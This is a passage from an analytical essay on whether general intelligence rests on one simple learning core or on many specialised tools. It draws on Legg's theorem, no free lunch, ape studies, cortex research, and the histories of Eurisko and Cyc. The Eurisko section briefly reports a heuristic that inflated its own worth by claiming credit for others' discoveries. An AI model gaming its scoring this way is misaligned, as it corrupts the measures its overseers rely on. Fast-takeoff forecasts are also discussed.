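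Legg concluded that no elegant and highly general theory of prediction could also be a method for writing a working program. He also proved that beyond a certain complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular predictor is this general. Researchers would therefore have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

The theorem concerns the predictor before it has learned anything, so it supports the many-tools view less than it seems to. A short program that looks for repetition can learn a random million-bit string that repeats forever, and it then contains a million bits of content that no programmer gave it. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's picture of a small architecture that acquires its own knowledge.

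The extra bits don't have to be a stock of skills, either. Legg described a predictor whose complexity is close to his lower limit. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts from those that match the data so far. To determine when to stop waiting for programs that will produce no more output, it uses a stored count of the programs that produce output forever. That count takes about n bits to write down, which is nearly all of the predictor's complexity, and the rest is one short, general procedure.

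The sequences that require complex predictors are also practically impossible to compute. Legg showed that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates taking at most 2^n steps to reach the nth bit, which covers anything a real machine could produce. But this predictor is too slow to be useful. After n bits, it tries every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. By the hundredth bit, it would be running about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. The one-core view needs a program that is both short and fast, and Legg's paper does not rule one out for the problems people care about.

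He noted that his argument still works if complexity includes computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is itself fairly quick to compute. That sequence is made by copying the predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts. A clever opponent might behave this way, but the weather doesn't, so whether a short and fast learner can be good at most things depends on what problems the world contains.

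### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved a family of results that seem to rule out general learners. One of them, as stated by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, is that every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible problems with yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a program has seen the records of a hundred patients and must say whether each of two new patients has a certain disease. Both might have it, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the program answers yes for both, it gets two, one, one and zero answers right in those four cases, an average of one out of two. Any other pair of answers has the same average. The hundred records don't raise it, because the no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all four cases are equally likely whatever the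 records contain.

The theorem holds because of that assumption, which describes a world where past observations don't help predict anything. Almost all of the problems in the average are noise. At most about two in a million random strings of bits can be compressed by twenty bits or more, whereas Goldblum and colleagues compressed the answers in real datasets by far more. Legg and Hutter had also replied that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because their measure gives simple environments more weight.

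A structured world might still need a different learner for each kind of structure. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which are designed for images. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks into images, although the tables have no spatial structure, and still proved that the networks would do better than chance on new cases. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple sequences, even before training, when their settings are random. This is good evidence that a single bias toward simple patterns is useful in very different fields. It is weaker evidence that a general learner can match a specialised one, because the proof only shows that the networks do better than chance.

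They also examined a program that tries many learning methods on part of the data and keeps whichever does best on the rest. Choosing among many methods this way reduced accuracy very little. Such a program partly fits both views, since it has many tools but uses a short, general rule to choose between them.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner has to assume something about the world. People on both sides of the debate can accept this, because the theorem doesn't determine how much a learner must assume. A mind might need only a general preference for simplicity, or thousands of separate expectations about objects, faces and grammar.

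### Learning ability and lists of abilities

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while having little ability to cope with a new one. Skill, he wrote, is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

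Other definitions list abilities or set standards of performance. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow "Virtuoso" system. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a catalogue of human cognitive abilities that a general system should match, and a separate definition from 2025 lists ten abilities.

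Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, but one practised for a hundred games and the other for ten million. A test that measures only performance would give them the same score. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless its designers had built in more knowledge of the game. A look-up table would score poorly by his definition because all of its skill comes from what its makers put in.

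The contrast is not absolute. The table of levels in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes learning new skills among the tasks a general system must manage. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data, although they chose not to reward efficient use of computing power. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

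The choice of definition affects which view looks right. A big enough collection of specialised programs could meet almost any standard of performance, so defining intelligence by performance favours the many-tools view. Chollet's definition counts only the ability to add to the collection, not the collection itself. This seems closer to what Yudkowsky meant by intelligence, but it does not show that the ability to learn is simple, because efficient learning may itself depend on much of what Hanson called content.

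Measuring efficiency is difficult too. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use abstract puzzles that people find easy and that he designed to resist memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two prominent figures in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because humans cannot hold enough positions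 in memory.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, under the no free lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

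In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They replied that even if brains can in theory compute anything, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot see their blind spots.

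Both arguments are weak. A laptop can also compute anything given enough time and memory, but it has no intelligence until somebody writes the software. Legg's short predictor can learn almost anything in theory, but it would take longer than the age of the universe. The tiny sliver matters little because nearly all possible problems are the patternless ones in the no-free-lunch average, and a mind loses nothing by failing at them. A useful comparison covers problems that have some structure and that somebody might want to solve. People's poor play at chess and their invention of the game are both relevant to that comparison.

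Goldfeder and colleagues have better arguments for specialisation. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity. Many large models send each input to a specialised part of the network, which suggests that even apparently general systems benefit from a division of labour. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, owed its success to a design and training specific to that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry will beat specialists at either job. They also argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, but this assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. They acknowledge that learning one task can help with another when the two share structure.

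They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which is the capacity to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all. They measure it by how fast a system picks up new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, though they won't call this intelligence general. LeCun has since argued, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, that real intelligence appears in solving new problems without prior training, rather than in accumulated knowledge or skills.

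LeCun's position is therefore less favourable to the many-tools view than his attack on general intelligence suggests. A system that could learn any useful task quickly would have much of what the one-core view describes. Goldfeder and colleagues expect such a system to need several kinds of model working together, and they reject a single architecture for everything. But they agree that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, even if that system must still specialise in proteins. An industry could then use the same method to build thousands of specialised systems.

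## The step from chimpanzees to humans

Humans are the only species known to have done physics or engineering, so how we acquired these abilities is the oldest evidence in the dispute. Our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Since then humans, but not chimpanzees, have invented farming, calculus and spacecraft. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of a core architecture. Natural selection cannot have favoured skill at orbital mechanics, chemistry or accounting, because our ancestors never had to do them. Yet people acquired the capacity for all of these together, through what seem to be modest changes to an ape's brain. He concluded that the changes must have improved something general, and that a modest improvement to an AI design might also bring many abilities at once.

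The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, though modest, could include many separate adjustments to the brain. About 35 million single letters of DNA differ between the two genomes, and roughly half of those changes arose on the human side. Most have little or no effect, but if even one in a thousand affected the brain, that would be more than 17,000 changes. Six million years is too short for evolution to have designed a new kind of brain from scratch, but this doesn't mean that a single change accounts for most of the difference.

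### Culture and its threshold

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson replied that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Chimpanzees also learn habits from one another, but not enough of them. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support of this kind, so our ancestors could have passed that point without a large advance in brain architecture.

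This would also explain why humans ended up so far ahead. When farming and industry spread, latecomers could copy the pioneers and still gained a great deal, but chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them. To explain why chimpanzees don't do even simple jobs in human society, Hanson pointed out that people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species. Most animals refuse to take orders, even when they are clever enough to understand them.

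The biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland modelled how such a threshold could arise. Suppose a skill passes from one individual to the next, and each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability p. On average, the first failure comes at attempt 1/(1 − p), which is the 10th attempt if p is 90%, the 20th if it is 95% and the 100th if it is 99%. A slightly better memory can therefore make a skill last much longer, which gives people more time to improve it.

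The AI researcher Richard Ngo used this result in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to suggest that the usefulness of culture rises abruptly. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, as catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so skills would become teachable one after another as copying improved, and the total number need not jump. Ngo thought this was a good point, but added that reliable copying probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

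Experiments have found a large gap between children and apes here. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. After more than 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children, unlike the animals, taught one another.

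In a later experiment, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, for three months, and none of them solved it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group to solve it, and 14 others picked up the skill. Chimpanzees can evidently learn from others what they fail to invent, which narrows the gap between them and humans. This fits Hanson's picture of an ability that apes have too little of, though the experiment did not test whether they could build on what they had learned.

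### Young children compared with apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, children should beat apes by similar margins on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, dealing with space, quantities and causes. Others were social, dealing with learning from others, communicating, and understanding what others see and want.

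| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialised skills for learning from other people, which children then use to learn the rest of their culture. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which gives their conclusion some further support because it shows that the two kinds of skill can evolve separately.

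The social gap is less solid than it appears from the totals. Copying a demonstrated solution involved only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. Upbringing also matters, since apes that people had raised in a rich social setting scored much like the children when Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) gave them similar tests. The children were also very young, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a general ability that takes years to improve performance might not have shown up in the children's scores yet.

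Herrmann and colleagues also raised the possibility that humans may be distinctive in grasping hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. The children did better than the apes on the three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting. A general grasp of hidden causes would be much closer to a single core architecture. Even a talent for social learning is an unusual tool, because it improves a person's abilities in every field that somebody else already knows about.

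### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's. To find out whether it is also built differently, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to dissolve brain tissue and count the cell nuclei left in the liquid. She and her colleagues reported in 2009 that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex, its folded outer layer. This is roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, because rodents' neurons get bigger and sparser as their brains grow. The human average comes from only four men's brains, but the comparison with other primates does not depend on the exact number.

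Both sides can use this result. If a human brain is mostly a larger ape brain, Hanson is right that no great architectural advance separates us from apes. But perhaps apes already had the core, and physics became possible once there was enough of it. The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. By one count, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. Pilot whales have no hands, one of the things Hanson thought culture needed.

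AI Impacts considered whether the effect of brain size means that AI will leap ahead when developers give it more hardware. It argued that if extra hardware helped so much, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reached any particular level. AI would improve suddenly only if the opportunity to benefit from more hardware appeared suddenly.

### What selection favoured

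AI Impacts also questioned whether there was a jump at all. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the activities at which people now excel. It is unclear whether humans surpassed earlier hominids in that kind of success by more than those hominids had surpassed other animals. If evolution had selected for human-like achievements, there might well have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable.

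Christiano used the same point to argue that AI progress will be smoother than human evolution. Chimpanzees are nearly useless for building technology because nothing selected them for it, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he argued that selection neglected culture because it cannot favor skills for their future value to distant descendants, and because it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing their knowledge on.

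In the comments there, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The physicist's skill at algebra rises suddenly, but only because all the earlier effort had gone into physics.

Ngo was less sure that selection was to blame. He considered three explanations for the lack of advanced culture in other animals:

- Culture is of little use until a species' other abilities are good enough (40% likely to be the main reason).
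- It would have been useful, but selection on individuals missed it, since language needs a listener as well as a speaker and speakers may lie (45%).
- The skills are too complex to evolve easily (15%).

The first explanation suggests that AI could reach a similar threshold, whatever developers select for. The second supports Christiano's view, but Ngo pointed out that animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite the same obstacles, often beginning among relatives. He gave a 50% chance that selection for culture would have made human progress much less abrupt, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he doubted that such remote questions still captured the original dispute.

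In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that part of the human leap came from a sharp cultural shift that would not occur when people train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI has other advantages, since people can enlarge a computer system and link its parts in ways that are impossible with brains. He thought human history should lead us to expect strange thresholds in AI too, and that people imagine a smooth path for AI only because they don't yet know what will happen. Ngo then argued that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from, whereas AI systems will have people around to do whatever they cannot yet do, which should smooth their effect on the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely.

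Yudkowsky's point about strange thresholds is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't help predict where a threshold would be or how much would change there. The threshold that humans crossed seems unlikely to recur, since developers can train AI systems on humanity's written culture from the start.

### One learning algorithm in the cortex

The case for a core also draws on the structure of the brain. The cortex handles much of perception, language and planning, yet it looks similar almost everywhere, with about six layers of cells. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of the cortex carries out the same basic operation, and that its areas differ mainly in what they are connected to.

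Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested this idea by rewiring newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. In an experiment published in 2000, rewired ferrets learned to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. When the researchers then showed a light that only the rewired side of the brain could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

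This is strong evidence that cortical tissue is flexible, but the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal visual cortex and the animals saw less sharply. In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed the classic studies of brain reorganisation and argued that brain areas mostly strengthen abilities they already had. An area that seems to take on a new job may already have been able to do some of it.

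The cortex also has specialised regions. One responds strongly to faces and is in roughly the same place in nearly everyone. Damage around it can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise most objects. However, a specialised region need not be innate. Literate people have a region for written words, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced such a region. Experience and inheritance both seem to matter for faces. Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face regions, while Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) found face responses in the usual place in people blind from birth, who explored the faces by touch.

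Much of what is innate may lie in the signals that train the cortex. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposes that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, measures of error or success that a learning system works to improve. Different ones might train different parts of the cortex. In a conversation with Patel, he compared them to a lot of computer code that sets a curriculum for each part of the brain at each stage of development. If he is right, even a perfectly uniform cortex would depend on a lot of inherited information about what to learn.

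### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the fullest recent case for a core in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that it is the main source of human intelligence. For those who doubt this, he adds that the whole brain's design has to fit in a rather small genome. Dozens of theories of the cortex disagree with one another, and none has produced a simulation that can do what people do. He infers that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it.

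The genome's small size is weaker evidence for a single core architecture than it first appears. Its three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so much of the wiring must come from general rules and learning. But even if only 1% of the genome described the brain, that would be 7.5 megabytes, enough for a program several thousand pages long with plenty of room for special-purpose parts.

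Byrnes expects that large language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI will, in perhaps 5 to 25 years. He guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained on roughly one gaming graphics card. Once this kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. He does not think the AI would have to improve itself to advance this fast.

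Byrnes argued in the post that progress can be slow only if something holds it back, and he couldn't see what would. Critics in the comments repeated Christiano's point that a worse version will come first. They argued that developers would begin with an algorithm perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, run it in huge data centres and combine it with language models, so progress would be spread over years. One critic suggested that the number of discoveries needed could also slow progress. Evolution works by small steps that must each be useful, so the brain's algorithm might combine twenty innovations. Byrnes thinks a system would need nearly all of them before it could do anything that language models cannot. This is possible, but it is an additional assumption, and a uniform cortex is not evidence for it.

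Another objection is that AI researchers have already found the core. One commenter cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both machine learning and neuroscience and thinks that machine learning has uncovered much of how the cortex works. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) gives a detailed account of the cortex and requires any such account to approximate a powerful learning algorithm already known to scale. If this objection is correct, there may be a core but no great discovery left to make.

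People's ability to learn from little data seems to support Byrnes. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most such comparisons are unfair, because people begin with evolved expectations and then add years of experience. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people.

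Byrnes replied that no known general algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also pointed out that more than 99% of the data entering the brain is visual, yet people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. This is a good argument against explaining human intelligence by the amount of sensory experience. But blind people also inherit the evolved expectations, so the comparison can't show how much those expectations contribute.

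### Modules for parts of a task

Byrnes observes that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that any of them can take up industrial design without being bred for it. This repeats Yudkowsky's point about orbital mechanics, and it rules out a brain with a separate module for each profession. But most people who believe in mental modules suppose that they handle parts of tasks, such as judging distances or following the structure of a sentence.

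A brain full of specialised modules could invent physics if it had enough of them and some general ability to combine them. Someone designing a bridge, for example, could combine a sense of space that evolved for moving through trees with a sense of number that evolved for comparing amounts of food. A new profession would require only a new combination of existing modules.

A brain made of many specialized modules should be good at new tasks that resemble old ones and surprisingly bad at others. People fit this pattern, since most can learn to drive within weeks but hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head, although the multiplication takes far less computation. This is only weak evidence for modules, because a general learner with a small working memory might have the same trouble with multiplication.

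## The General Problem Solver, Eurisko and Cyc

AI researchers tried to build a general core long before they argued about the cortex. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its method of solving problems separate from its information about any particular problem. Given the right information, the same method would in principle work on logic, puzzles or algebra. They called the method means-ends analysis:

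1. Compare the current situation with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is possible, take it and return to step 1.
4. If something prevents it, make removing the obstacle a new goal and apply the same procedure to that.

Newell and Simon's example was a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current state and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the goal. A repair shop has batteries but doesn't know the parent wants one, so the next goal is to tell the shop, which the parent can do by telephone.

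By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had applied the program to eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simple integrals. This was real generality, but the problems were all small and exactly defined, and people had to prepare each one by describing the possible situations and actions and writing the table that matched actions to differences. In the nursery-school example, someone must already have entered that cars reduce distance and that repair shops have batteries. Problems beyond toy ones also had far too many possibilities to search. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, and means-ends analysis helps little in choosing among them unless the table is very good.

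Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, concluded that a program's performance depends mainly on the knowledge it contains about its subject, and much less on its method of reasoning. He and others called this the knowledge principle. Much of his evidence came from Dendral, a program he and his colleagues at Stanford began in 1965. Dendral worked out a molecule's structure from the masses of its fragments, using chemists' rules about where molecules tend to break. For example, a protein may well break at the bond between two amino acids, but not at a double bond between carbon and oxygen.

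Dendral's success is good evidence that expertise in one subject takes a lot of knowledge. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Dendral and the many "expert systems" that followed it were useless outside their subjects. For example, a medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles if the user mentioned reddish spots.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that would acquire its own expertise. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an archival history of Lenat's work, begins with the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. The program started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but then ran out of interesting things to find.

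Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. N heuristics would therefore make about 24N contributions, enough for about N discoveries. A program with a fixed set of heuristics would eventually stop making discoveries, so Lenat built Eurisko to discover new heuristics as well.

In Eurisko, Lenat stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, with entries for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth. One heuristic could therefore be applied to another. For example, one rule was that if a condition is rarely true, a looser version may be more interesting. Two sets are rarely equal, so Eurisko could look for sets of the same size instead. If a heuristic rarely applied, Eurisko could use the same rule to loosen its conditions. It tried out the new heuristics, adjusted their worth according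 to the results and used the most valuable ones more often.

In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships. Most players built about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. In a typical round, Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost five. At that rate, the opponent would have no ships left after four rounds and Eurisko would still have 36, so most opponents soon resigned. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published them only a week before the event, but Eurisko won again.

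Some of what Eurisko learned was useful for more than one problem. It had found that the best design is usually just short of extreme, and this still worked under the new rules. It also made its fleets symmetrical because symmetry had helped when it designed computer chips. These are modest examples of transfer, since Eurisko reused rules of thumb rather than a new way of thinking.

Lenat did much of the work. He entered the rules of the game and the first heuristics, and each morning he checked the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and added others. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%. The game was also easy to exploit, since the runner-up that year had arrived at a similar fleet without Eurisko. Without supervision, Eurisko could get stuck. One new heuristic soon earned nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list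 of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced something valuable.

Eurisko eventually ran out of discoveries too. Its new heuristics came from heuristics about heuristics, which were exhausted after about a dozen uses. Lenat concluded that a hundred hand-written heuristics might produce a thousand rules, while a hundred heuristics about heuristics might produce a thousand heuristics and, through them, ten thousand rules.

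Lenat also realised that the Automated Mathematician owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language he wrote it in. A small change to a Lisp program for one mathematical function often produced another interesting function, but similar changes to a heuristic nearly always produced nonsense. The program's seemingly general method of discovery had relied partly on mathematical knowledge built into Lisp. Lenat designed a new language for Eurisko to get around this.

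Yudkowsky thought Eurisko was limited because it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat thought it lacked ordinary knowledge about the world. Either could be right, because nobody tested these explanations by adding the knowledge Eurisko supposedly lacked and running it again. Lenat never published the code, so other researchers could not test which parts of the program mattered.

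### Writing down common sense

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand. Eurisko had run out of ideas, and he believed people avoid this by drawing analogies from a vast stock of everyday knowledge. People also learn largely by noticing how new things resemble what they already know, so the more they know, the more easily they learn.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) compares "The box is in the pen" with "The pen is in the box". Anyone who knows a few things about boxes and pens can tell that the first pen is an enclosure and the second is for writing. A program without that knowledge cannot understand what it reads, so it cannot get the knowledge by reading. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with about a million hand-written statements. Cyc would then be able to learn by reading and conversation, and eventually by doing experiments. This was a version of the many-tools view in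 which people had to supply the tools only until the program had enough to learn more by itself.

Lenat's team started with encyclopaedia articles, but found that they needed the knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader has it. One such fact is that people have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The team wrote these facts in a formal language. Two simple statements, without some of the punctuation, look like this:

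`(isa Socrates Human)`

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

The first line means that Socrates is human, and the second means that anything human is mortal. The program substitutes Socrates for `?X` and derives `(Mortal Socrates)`.

Longer conclusions take many such steps. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A single general reasoning program proved too slow, so Cyc's builders added specialised programs for particular kinds of inference, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. They had set out to collect facts, but they also needed many reasoning tools.

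Most common sense has exceptions, so Cyc treated most statements as true by default and weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion. It could infer that a bird called Pingu can fly, then withdraw that conclusion when told that Pingu is a penguin. Each statement also belonged to one or more contexts. For instance, people can usually see one another's noses, but not in total darkness.

General rules saved Cyc's developers a lot of work. For example, Cyc had about a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors", plus a general rule that professions are otherwise largely unrelated. Lenat points out that the general rule spared his team from writing another million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons".

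By 1995 Cyc had taken about 100 person-years and contained roughly a million hand-written statements about 100,000 concepts. Lenat was optimistic that it would learn from text within the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that it would have 100 million statements by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows. Liu estimates that after four decades Cyc had about 30 million statements and had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years, with no evidence of general intelligence.

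In 2016 Lenat gave "the doneness of Cyc" as one reason for a new commercial push. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and give a chain of reasoning for each choice. But Liu found that all of Cyc's known commercial applications used standard methods, and that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks.

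If the pump had started working, the cost of adding a statement should also have fallen dramatically. Liu estimates that it fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. This is a modest improvement over such a long period, and part of it may have come from encoding existing written business rules.

### "I Heart Cyc"

In late 2008 Yudkowsky praised Eurisko and wrote that Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias with "I Heart Cyc". He argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Earlier researchers had started almost every project from scratch, whereas Lenat's team had built a single knowledge base of spectacular size and scope. Hanson acknowledged complaints about Cyc's logical format and secrecy, but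 thought any project so large would attract them. He also conceded that Cyc still had only a small fraction of common sense.

Hanson expected other serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. He also thought that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. That guess was reasonable, since Cyc's statements are far tidier than prose, but it was wrong. Language models learned from ordinary writing, and few researchers outside Lenat's company ever used Cyc.

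Yudkowsky, who equated intelligence with the ability to learn, replied that Cyc was only a store of sentences and consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". In the comments Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and seeing what the AI could still do. A chess computer would play just as well. Cyc could still derive statements like "G17 is G52", but Yudkowsky thought nothing in it would connect these symbols to Socrates or death. He added that a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

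Hanson answered that the test was a poor one, because scrambling every word a person hears and speaks would also leave them unable to converse. This is only partly convincing, because such a person could still recognise a dog and learn a new word for it, while Cyc had nothing else to rely on. But Yudkowsky's test also proves less than he thought. A language model receives words as arbitrary numbers, and if its developers shuffled those numbers consistently before training, it would learn just as much. Arbitrary symbols can evidently support much useful knowledge if a system learns enough about how people use them.

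In 2011 Yudkowsky said Cyc was evidence against Hanson's view, because Lenat had put a lot of knowledge into it and nothing dramatic had happened. Hanson replied that nobody had known how much would be enough. Yudkowsky said this made the theory not quite unfalsifiable, but more and more falsified as the years went by. Writing after the debate, Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

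### Too little content or the wrong kind

If each of Cyc's 30 million statements is worth about ten words of text, Cyc contains the equivalent of 300 million words. A language model trained on 30 trillion words learns from 100,000 times as much text. Cyc had too little content by that standard, and no team could have entered the rest by hand.

But 300 million words is about three times what a 12-year-old has heard. The comparison is rough, because children also have their senses and whatever evolution built in, but it suggests that Cyc probably didn't fail simply because it had too few statements. Hanson's suggestion that Cyc had the wrong kind of content is more plausible. He counts mental habits as content, along with facts, and Lenat's team could not write down the many habits that people use but can't put into words.

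Cyc's failure is therefore strong evidence against building general intelligence from hand-written statements, and against Lenat's belief that a few million of them would lead to rapid learning. It is much weaker evidence that content is unimportant, because later systems did far better after learning vastly more of it. But they learned it through a general method, which Yudkowsky had said Cyc lacked.

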